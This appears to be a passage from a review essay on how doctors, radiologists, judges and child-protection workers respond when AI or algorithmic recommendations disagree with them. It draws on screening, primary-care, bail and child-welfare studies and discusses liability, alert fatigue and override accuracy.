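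Following the advice can also be negligent. An endorsement from NICE would normally make it reasonable to rely on a system, but not if the doctor used it for a purpose it wasn't designed for or ignored clinical signs that contradicted it. Berz argues that the doctor may have a duty to investigate further when the consequences could be grave and the system gives no discernible rationale.

NICE's endorsement of a system can change which choice is safer for the doctor, even if the medical evidence stays the same. Without the endorsement, she can usually defend keeping to accepted practice, and following an unexplained recommendation is riskier for her. With it, following the system is easier to defend, and she needs to explain why she rejected a recommendation.

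A simple calculation shows how far the prospect of blame could shift the doctor's decisions. Suppose two possible mistakes would be equally bad for the patient, and after hearing contrary advice, the doctor thinks her own answer is right with probability $r$. If she cares only about the patient, she should keep her answer when $r$ is above 50%. Now suppose blame makes one mistake feel twice as bad to her as the other.

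| Mistake that brings extra blame | She keeps her own answer if $r$ is above |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Wrongly rejecting the advice | 67% |
| Wrongly following the advice | 33% |

A doctor who is 60% sure of her own answer would therefore give it up if she feared blame for rejecting the advice, and one who is only 40% sure would keep hers if she feared blame for following it. Both would be choosing the option they think is probably worse for the patient. McLaughlin and Spiess's model of recommendations produces the same effect, but its pressure comes only from going against the advice. Berz writes about what the law requires and doesn't measure how doctors respond, so the actual shift could be much smaller or larger than in the table.

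Record-keeping could reduce the imbalance. Berz wants doctors to document how they reached each decision, whether they accepted, modified or rejected the system's output. Jongsma and Sand similarly think that agreement needs justifying, but Berz's proposal requires a note instead of a second doctor. If a hospital asked for a note only when doctors rejected advice, accepting it would be less work as well as easier to defend. English judges may draw conclusions against a party that had a duty to keep evidence and didn't. Berz argues that they could do the same to a hospital or doctor when nobody has kept a system's outputs or recorded how the doctor used them.

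## Disagreement in breast screening and primary care

Breast screening services had rules for settling disagreements long before they used AI. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall her for further tests. An AI system added to this process can contradict a radiologist by flagging a scan they think is normal or passing one they think is suspicious.

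### An alert after the radiologist has answered

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports both kinds of disagreement in PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one of the two radiologists used AI-supported software for 260,739 of the women, and neither did for the rest.

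The system labeled a scan only when it was confident. It tagged 57% of scans as normal before anyone read them and classed 1.5% as highly suspicious, but the software didn't show radiologists the "highly suspicious" label at first. If a radiologist read one of these suspicious scans as normal, a "safety net" alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and she had to accept or reject it. She saw no alert if she had already found the scan suspicious, so every alert contradicted a reading she had just made.

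| Stage | Examinations in the AI group |
|---|---|
| System classed the scan as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 |
| Recall followed | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosis followed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women they recalled after accepting an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans for which the system gave no assessment.

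Disagreement in the other direction led to far fewer cancer diagnoses per recall. Radiologists sent 8,032 scans to a consensus conference even though the system had tagged them as normal. These led to 1,905 recalls, 82 biopsies and 20 cancer diagnoses. About 95 women were recalled for each cancer found, compared with fewer than three after an accepted alert.

The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, the AI group's recall rate would have been 15% below the control group's instead of 2.5% below, and its lead in cancer detection would have shrunk only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Still, radiologists who disagreed with the tag found 20 cancers. Whether reading those scans is worthwhile depends on how one weighs each early diagnosis against 95 recalls and the reading of about 7,700 scans.

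The tag doesn't seem to have discouraged radiologists from disagreeing. In the AI group, they sent 5.2% of the scans tagged as normal to a consensus conference, compared with 5.1% in the control group. These unadjusted figures are only a rough guide, because some radiologists in the control group had seen the tags in their worklists.

### How many cancers the alerts found

The PRAIM paper goes too far in stating that radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the alerts. For 152,970 women, or 59% of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI-supported software. The other read the scan without an alert and might have found it suspicious, which would have sent it to a consensus conference anyway. Even when both used the software, one might have spotted the cancer before seeing an alert. If the other radiologist would have caught 30% of the 204, for example, the alerts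 would account for about 143 detections.

Comparing the two groups gives a separate estimate. The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. Across 260,739 women, that difference would be about 260 extra cancers, with a margin of error from about 80 to 440. This range includes 204, but also numbers less than half as large.

The adjustment matters because radiologists chose when to use the software. The researchers adjusted for which radiologists had read each scan and whether the system had tagged it as normal, and several checks gave similar results. But they could not rule out every other difference between the groups, which a randomised trial would have done. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, found 20% more cancers with AI support, though the margin of error included no difference. The trial also used the AI to decide whether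 one or two radiologists read each scan, so it doesn't isolate the effect of alerts.

Some of the extra diagnoses may not have helped the women who received them. Of the 204 cancers, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, which in some women would never have caused harm. Among all the cancers in the study, the share was 19%. The adjusted rate of ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, but that increase could be due to chance.

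No one yet knows how well the radiologists chose which alerts to accept. They rejected 1,156, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer. Very few cancers would mean the radiologists discriminated well, but a cancer rate similar to that among the women whose alerts they accepted would mean they chose no better than chance.

Vara, the company that makes the system, employed some of the paper's authors and monitored the system's output while radiologists were using it. It also updated the software ten times during the study, so the results come from several versions.

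### Arbitration in the UK

British screening also uses two readers, and some centres ask further readers to arbitrate when the first two disagree. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, examined the effect of replacing the second reader with a tool from Google, using old scans of 45,602 women from two London centres. They kept both readers' original decisions in the "human arm" and replaced the second reader's decision with the tool's in the "AI arm".

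Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases. At one centre, only disagreements went to arbitration, much as they would under Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement. The other centre also sent cases that both first-stage readers had marked for recall. None of these decisions affected the women. The researchers knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months of the scan.

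In the table, "before" counts a woman as recalled if either first-stage reader, human or AI, flagged her for recall. The first three rows give the share of cancers each arm would have recalled, and the last gives specificity, the share of healthy women each arm would not have recalled.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
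| Cancers that surfaced between screenings (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women not recalled (44,879) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The 100% is true by definition, because the first group contains only cancers that the original readers had found. The second and third groups show whether AI could bring a diagnosis forward. Of those 371 women, the AI arm flagged 124 before arbitration and 31 after it, while the human arm flagged 51 before and 21 after. Arbitration therefore reduced the AI arm's lead from 73 cancers to 10, a difference too small to show that AI led to earlier detection.

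Arbitration also reduced needless worry and testing by cutting the number of healthy women facing recall in the AI arm from about 5,300 to 1,400. The AI arm performed about as well as the human arm, with half as many initial readings. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other. If an arbitration took five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time would still fall by about 40%.

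The readers overruled the tool in 93 cases where it had flagged a woman with cancer for recall and 2,307 where it had flagged a healthy woman. They therefore spared about 25 healthy women a recall for every cancer they dismissed. About 4% of the women in these 2,400 cases had cancer, compared with 20% of those ultimately recalled in the AI arm. If the readers could not tell which of the women had cancer, overruling the tool in all of these cases was defensible.

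Readers seem to have been unable to distinguish the tool's correct recalls from its mistaken ones when the cancers had originally been missed and emerged later. The paper's figures imply that the tool flagged about 37 of the cancers that surfaced between screenings and 68 of those found at the next one. Readers overruled 28 and 52 of these recalls, about three quarters of each group, and 74% of the tool's mistaken recalls. They discriminated well only on the cancers found at the original screening, where they overruled 13 of the tool's roughly 330 correct recalls.

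### What the arbitrators could see

The readers looked at the current mammograms and any from the previous screening round. They then saw the first reader's written opinion and the boxes the tool had drawn around suspicious areas. They didn't see how suspicious the tool had rated each box or the whole scan, so a borderline case looked the same as a near-certain one.

Often the boxes were in the wrong place. Warren and colleagues could check the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases:

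| What the tool had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without cancer | 36 |

In those 36 cases the tool gave the right recommendation for a wrong reason. A reader who found nothing wrong with the marked area was correct about that area. If the woman had been recalled, further tests might still have found her cancer, or she might have been sent home once they cleared the marked area. So it would be misleading to count all 93 cases as readers stubbornly refusing good advice.

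Earlier mammograms probably explain some of the other refusals. They were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all cases sent to arbitration in the AI arm, and readers said the scans had influenced the decision about two thirds of the time. A suspicious area that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually reassuring. Readers knew that the tool did not analyse earlier scans, and having information that a tool lacks is normally a good reason to overrule it.

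Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box, letting the tool analyse earlier scans, reducing false marks and telling readers how past cases turned out. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, so more experience might also help. Google employees co-wrote the study, and a British public research body funded it.

### Background alerts in Nairobi

Breast screening involves one decision, whether to recall the woman, but a primary care clinician makes several decisions about each patient, and a system can disagree with any of them. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a tool called AI Consult at 15 Nairobi clinics belonging to the company Penda Health. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice.

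Whenever the clinician finishes part of the patient's record, such as the examination notes or the diagnosis, AI Consult sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o. If the model finds nothing wrong, a green tick appears. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore, and a red alert blocks the screen until she acknowledges it. She can then change her decision or keep it. An earlier version gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

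Penda had to choose when to raise disagreements with clinicians. It first considered checking the record when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then she had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back. Penda therefore moved the checks earlier, while the clinician was still filling in the record. Clinicians in the English chest pain clinics had similarly kept every decision when the tool's advice arrived late.

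Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope while examining an infant. The sound can be a sign of a heart defect, but she thinks that on any other day she would have sent the child home. She credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and started treatment.

Penda measured the tool's effect by randomly giving half of the clinicians in each clinic access to it. For the others, the tool ran in "shadow mode", which recorded every alert but showed none. The study covered almost 40,000 visits from January to April 2025, and its main results come from the last seven weeks. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

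| Part of the visit | Fewer errors with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35% of the comparison group's visits and a treatment error in about 57%. With so many errors, even a moderately accurate system has many opportunities to help. But the panel judged the visits from the notes alone. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

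### How the Nairobi clinicians responded

At first, clinicians took little notice of the alerts. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Some alerts arrived too slowly to be useful. Penda made the tool faster, recruited respected colleagues to explain it, and told clinicians how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with others'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't.

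Clinicians also began to avoid the problems before the tool flagged them. The share of visits in which at least one part of the record started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45% to 50% in the comparison group. A low rate of disagreement may therefore be a sign that earlier disagreements were useful. The comparison group, where the tool ran in shadow mode, shows how often it would still have given red alerts if nobody had learned from it.

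Praising clinicians for resolving alerts is risky, because someone who accepted every alert would score best, even though there was often no error when an alert was left unresolved. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended with a green tick. For the choice of tests, the colour had no clear relation to errors.

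Responding to alerts took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits where the tool checked the record most often.

It is less clear whether patients benefited. In a follow-up call about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer the call.

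Two patients died in cases that staff reported as safety concerns. One was a young adult in the comparison group who had chest pain. The tool had produced several red alerts, but the clinician could not see them. The other was an infant in the AI group who had low oxygen levels. The tool had recommended giving oxygen, but this was early in the rollout, when alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the recommendation. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

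OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Employees of both OpenAI and Penda were among the authors. Both companies therefore had an interest in a good result, which is a reason to look for a trial that measures what happened to patients.

### A trial of patient outcomes

The global health organisation PATH announced a randomised trial of AI Consult in March 2025 (PATH, 2025). *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. An expert panel decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

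Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI Consult prevents treatment failure, though a modest benefit is possible.

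Such a benefit would be hard to detect because most patients in these clinics recover whatever the clinician does. If treatment fails for 20 patients in 1,000, a tool that prevented a fifth of those failures would change the outcome for only four. The trial also began only days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult.

NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre involved in the trial, credits the tool with better clinical decision-making. The evidence is that experts more often found the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. But the trial found no improvement in several specific decisions, including giving patients with a fever the right antibiotics and starting treatment for newly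 diagnosed high blood pressure, so it is safer to conclude that the notes improved.

The trial also measured how clinicians responded to disagreement. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

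That looks like a large loss of good advice, and it may partly explain why patients did no better. But an expert who reads a record may not know that a drug was out of stock or that the patient refused a test. Clinicians in the earlier study complained that AI Consult sometimes recommended drugs they couldn't get locally. It can also be sensible to follow only part of the advice when the rest is impractical.

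Both studies used GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models. A newer model might give better advice, but clinicians didn't fully follow most of the good advice they received, and a better model wouldn't necessarily change that.

### Does it matter who goes first?

In PRAIM, the safety-net alerts came after the radiologist's reading, but the "normal" tags came before it. AI Consult comments on what the clinician has just entered. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders by randomly assigning 70 American physicians to use a customised version of GPT-4 as either a first or a second opinion on written cases. The second-opinion group diagnosed each case using ordinary reference sources, then gave the system both the case and their answers. It replied with its own analysis and compared that analysis with their answers.

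Physicians scored 85% with AI as a first opinion and 82% with AI as a second opinion, a difference that could be due to chance. The second-opinion group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis, so the advice helped. The system alone scored 87%, so by the gain conditions for complementarity, the physicians improved on their own performance but not on the system's.

Order seemed to matter more for the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that would affect a patient most. The first-opinion group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these decisions. After physicians in the second-opinion group saw the AI's analysis, their scores on them rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. With a system this accurate, people who start from its answer have an advantage over those who start from their own answer and may be reluctant to abandon it.

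But the physicians' answers also influenced the system. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view, and it often failed to. Its list of possible diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of a sample of 29 second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of a matching sample in which it had not seen the physician's answers. Because the system usually listed five diagnoses, repeating the physician's three left room for only two new ones.

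The trial therefore changed two things at once. In the second-opinion group, the physician answered before seeing the system's analysis, which kept the physician's judgement independent. But the system received the physician's answers before producing its analysis, which made its agreement less informative. A hospital could keep the physician's judgement independent without this drawback by running the system on the case alone and showing the result only after the physician has answered. PRAIM's safety net worked this way, but radiologists could see its "normal" tags before they read the scan.

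The trial leaves open whether that arrangement would beat showing the AI's answer first. This probably depends on whether the physician or the system is more accurate. Starting from the system's answer is risky if the system is often wrong. The written cases in this trial suited the system well because they already contained all the relevant findings, which a physician in a clinic has to discover.

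### When a system disagrees too often

Clinicians may start to dismiss decision support that routinely disagrees with them, as prescription alerts show. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of alerts about problems such as allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of the alerts. The habit of dismissing alerts because so many turn out to be unimportant is usually called alert fatigue.

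*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted about 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia, including more than three for every drug that clinicians ordered for inpatients. Clinicians overrode 95% and gave no reason for more than a third.

Many alerts should be overridden, so a high override rate isn't bad in itself. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that only 28 of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, though the researchers had chosen drugs because physicians often overrode their alerts. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged anywhere from 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate. Physicians were usually right to override allergy alerts, for example because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. They were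 less often right to override warnings about older patients or people with kidney disease.

Clinicians sometimes dismiss important alerts along with unimportant ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction warnings at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where many unimportant ones had already been filtered out. Clinicians accepted 40% of the warnings. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68% appropriate. Many of the others exposed patients to serious risks, such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

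A more sensitive system can prevent fewer mistakes than a less sensitive one. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions contain a dangerous mistake, and that clinicians correct every mistake whose alert they read carefully. They can't tell in advance which alerts matter, and they read a smaller share when there are more alerts.

| Per 1,000 prescriptions | Selective system | Sensitive system |
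|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 20 | 200 |
| of which point to a dangerous mistake | 6 | 9 |
| Share of alerts that clinicians read carefully | 90% | 40% |
| Mistakes they correct | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The sensitive system detects more mistakes, but clinicians would have to read 60% of its alerts carefully just to match the selective one. They would also spend more time on it, reading 120 alerts instead of 18. Settling disagreements therefore takes clinicians' time and leaves them less attention for later ones.

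This helps explain some design choices in breast screening and in Nairobi. Vara set a high threshold for its safety net, and radiologists saw an alert for fewer than 1% of the women in the AI group. Google's tool flagged about 7% of healthy women, and arbitrators overruled most of those recalls. Penda reserved the red alert for serious problems, then relaxed its standard for incomplete patient histories because the tool was flagging them too often. Some clinicians still complained of alert fatigue.

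Designers can also learn from overrides which alerts to keep. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Disagreement* that this requires knowing why the clinician refused. She may know something about the patient that isn't in the record, disagree about the treatment, lack time, or have to follow a local protocol. Or she may agree that a drug is right but refer the patient to a specialist because she has never prescribed it. If 35 of 50 doctors refuse a recommendation for that last reason, a system that learned only from their choices would stop making it, even though the doctors needed training. Acceptances also need interpreting, because a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations reveals little by accepting another. The paper comes from a company that works in this field, and it proposes a method but doesn't test it.

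Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, propose using past disagreements to direct attention. They studied a chest X-ray system at a hospital in Vietnam, where the final report differed from the system's output on an average of 6.5% of judgements. The radiologist saw the system's findings before writing the report, so this figure probably understates how often the radiologist and the system would have disagreed if they had worked independently. One radiologist wrote more than 99% of the reports.

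Under their proposal, a model would predict which findings the radiologist would dispute, and the software would put the urgent ones at the top of the screen. If the radiologist then rejected an urgent finding that was likely to be correct, a second reader would break the tie. That reader would answer a neutral question, such as whether the patient has a collapsed lung, without seeing the radiologist's or the system's conclusion. In a simulation, the proposal reduced radiologists' workload by 4.8% even when 5% of disagreements about urgent findings went to a second reader, but the researchers had to guess how much effort each step would take.

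## When judges and child protection workers override a recommendation

Warren and colleagues could count the cancers that readers had dismissed, because every woman's later medical record was available whatever the readers had decided. Courts have no such record for defendants they detain, because nobody learns how those people would have behaved if released.

| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
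|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommends release | Outcome known | Outcome unknown |
| Algorithm recommends detention | Outcome known | Outcome unknown |

Researchers can therefore check the outcomes of lenient overrides but not harsh ones. They also can't estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants alone. Judges have already detained some people with low risk scores who seemed dangerous, so those they released may be safer than the low-score group as a whole.

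### Comparing judges and an algorithm at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judges received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation. They overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release, or 18% overall. The study measured misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

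A judge might override because she wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. Only the disagreement about risk tests her skill at prediction. The researchers therefore compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If she releases 80%, the benchmark is the misconduct rate that would result from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does will match the benchmark exactly, even if she releases more or fewer of them than its designers wanted.

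Estimating the benchmark and comparing the judges with it takes three steps:

1. Take all defendants with scores at or below some cutoff. Judges differ in how many of them they release, and the court assigns judges more or less at random within a shift, so they all see similar defendants. Plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, then extend the line to a release rate of 100%. That point estimates how much misconduct there would be if everyone in the group went free.
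2. Repeat this for other cutoffs, to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
3. Estimate what share of judges did better or worse than the algorithm, allowing for chance.

Without the random assignment of judges, the data would be compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the benchmark, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Misconduct among the people judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the benchmark, a large gap given the overall rate of about 16%. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crimes.

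They also estimate, with much less certainty, that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The extended line puts the rate for all defendants at 14.7%, which implies that judges detained the safer defendants, only about 9% of whom would have committed misconduct. But the 14.7% could easily be off by two points. If the true figure were 16.7%, about 21% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and judges as a group would have done better than chance. The margin of error for the 69% therefore runs from about 41% to 97%.

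### What the better judges did

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Individual results were too noisy to identify these judges reliably, so the researchers put every judge with at least a modest chance of beating the algorithm in a "high-skill" group and compared that group with the rest. Misconduct was 1.5 points below the benchmark for the high-skill group and 3.5 points above it for the others. Sorting judges by their results probably exaggerates this gap, because some were lucky. But the differences weren't all luck, since a judge who did one point worse than another in the first half of her cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

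Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. They differed in how they weighed information the algorithm did not use. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct well. They gave less weight to warnings from pretrial officers, such as that a defendant posed a threat to others, even though these warnings did predict misconduct.

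The weaker judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail, although the reports did not cover defendants' finances. A defendant's release then depends partly on whether he can pay, which may explain why some judges' results looked almost random. The better judges more often imposed conditions such as drug treatment or supervision. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and finances, and less to race.

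Irrelevant events seem to have affected the weaker judges more. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges showed no such drop. Misconduct among the people released barely changed.

The judges differ in many ways, so these comparisons don't prove that copying the better judges' habits would improve anyone's decisions. Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted skill. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group.

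### A randomised trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues can compare error rates in their Wisconsin trial despite the missing outcomes, because cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a recommendation. The number of defendants per 1,000 who would behave if released without bail, $H$, is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Without the recommendation | With it |
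|---|---|---|
| Released and misbehaved | 150 | 148 |
| Released and behaved | 600 | 612 |
| Needlessly required to pay bail | $H-600$ | $H-612$ |
| Total errors | $H-450$ | $H-464$ |

The recommendation prevents 14 errors in this example, whatever $H$ is.

The real trial showed no such improvement. The judge agreed with the recommendation more often after seeing it, but the error rate didn't change, and the judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases either way. The recommendation seems to have changed which defendants had to pay without making the choice more accurate, as one would expect if the judge followed it without distinguishing much between good and bad advice. The data cover about 1,900 cases, and Grimon and Mills (2026) note in *Better Together?* that the trial involved only one judge, so other judges might respond differently.

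This limited effect is fairly typical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on risk scores in criminal courts and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The scores are also not very accurate. The review cites an analysis of six pretrial tools whose area under the curve ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, meaning that if one defendant goes on to commit misconduct and another doesn't, the tool gives the first a higher score about two thirds of the time.

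Ben-Michael and colleagues also find that the algorithm alone would have made more errors than the judge, at least in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. They can make this comparison because the algorithm was usually harsher than the judge. The two disagreed in 284 of the cases where the judge did not see the recommendation. In 195 of these, the judge released someone for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail, so the outcome is known. The researchers have to consider a range of possible outcomes only for the other 89, where the judge imposed cash bail and the algorithm recommended release.

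This result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that an algorithm beat 90% of judges, because the two studies make different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compare the algorithm with judges at the same release rate, so its overall harshness or leniency doesn't affect the result. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the Dane County algorithm's recommendations as they stand, and it recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases. That algorithm may have ranked defendants well by risk but recommended bail at too low a level of risk.

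The error rate also gives equal weight to needless bail and mistaken release. A court that considered a missed hearing three times as bad as needless bail would require bail whenever the chance of a missed hearing was above 25%. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), similarly suggests that the recommendations may be too severe unless a court puts great weight on preventing misconduct.

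### Recommendations as cover

A judge may follow a recommendation without changing her view of the defendant. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a change in Kentucky that separates a recommendation from the prediction behind it. Judges there could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law introduced a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The ratings stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant.

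Albright's model resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's, except that a mistake harms the judge less if she followed the recommendation. Suppose she is normally lenient only if the risk of misconduct is below 10%. If a recommendation to be lenient lets her share the blame and halves the harm to her from a mistake, the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant whose risk she puts at 15% now avoids money bail, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

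The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about half under the law, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, although the law should have changed nothing if recommendations affected only judges' predictions. Some of the increase came from judges who had previously ignored the risk ratings, which the law also required them to consider. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges could easily recognise these defendants as low-risk without a rating.

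Albright argues that judges changed their decisions because the recommendation protected them from blame. They may instead have read the law as a statement of what the legislature wanted and felt they should comply. In either case, they may not have changed their minds about the defendants. Albright also reports that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

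Pressure can also push judges towards harsh recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) find that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little.

### A risk score in child protection

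Grimon and Mills ran a larger trial in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The county investigates about 30% of them. The tool they tested gave each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The tool relied mainly on records of the family's past contact with child protection services, and workers could look up nearly all of these records themselves. It did not use the new allegation.

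The tool didn't recommend whether to investigate, so a team could not override it in the strict sense. But a team that decided not to investigate a child with a score of 20 was in effect disagreeing with it.

Grimon and Mills randomised households, and children kept the same assignment if someone reported them again. The trial covered 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. When the score was available, teams consulted it in at least 73% of cases. The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the first report. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as those for injuries or drug exposure, into a single index.

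| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Average harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 |

The 21% fall in injury admissions could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the fall in the overall index only just meets the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.046). The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance but not how to combine them, and a simple count of visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.10). The fall in the most severe cases was statistically clearer, but they hadn't planned that analysis. This is fairly good evidence that the tool helped, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

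### Better decisions without following the score

Teams that could see the score didn't investigate more children than teams that couldn't. In both groups, the chance of an investigation was about the same for children with high and low scores, so the benefit didn't come from following the score.

Teams did become better at choosing whom to investigate. Among the children they decided not to investigate, those whose team had seen the score later suffered 0.06 standard deviations less harm. Investigations can't have protected these children, since none took place, and randomisation had made the treatment and control groups similar to begin with. Teams with the score must therefore have chosen safer children to leave uninvestigated, unless the difference was due to chance (p is about 0.07). When teams had the score, investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited,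 compared with 6% in the control group.

If teams did not investigate safer children, they must have been investigating children at greater risk. Moving children between the two groups would not by itself reduce total harm, so the investigations probably protected some of the children.

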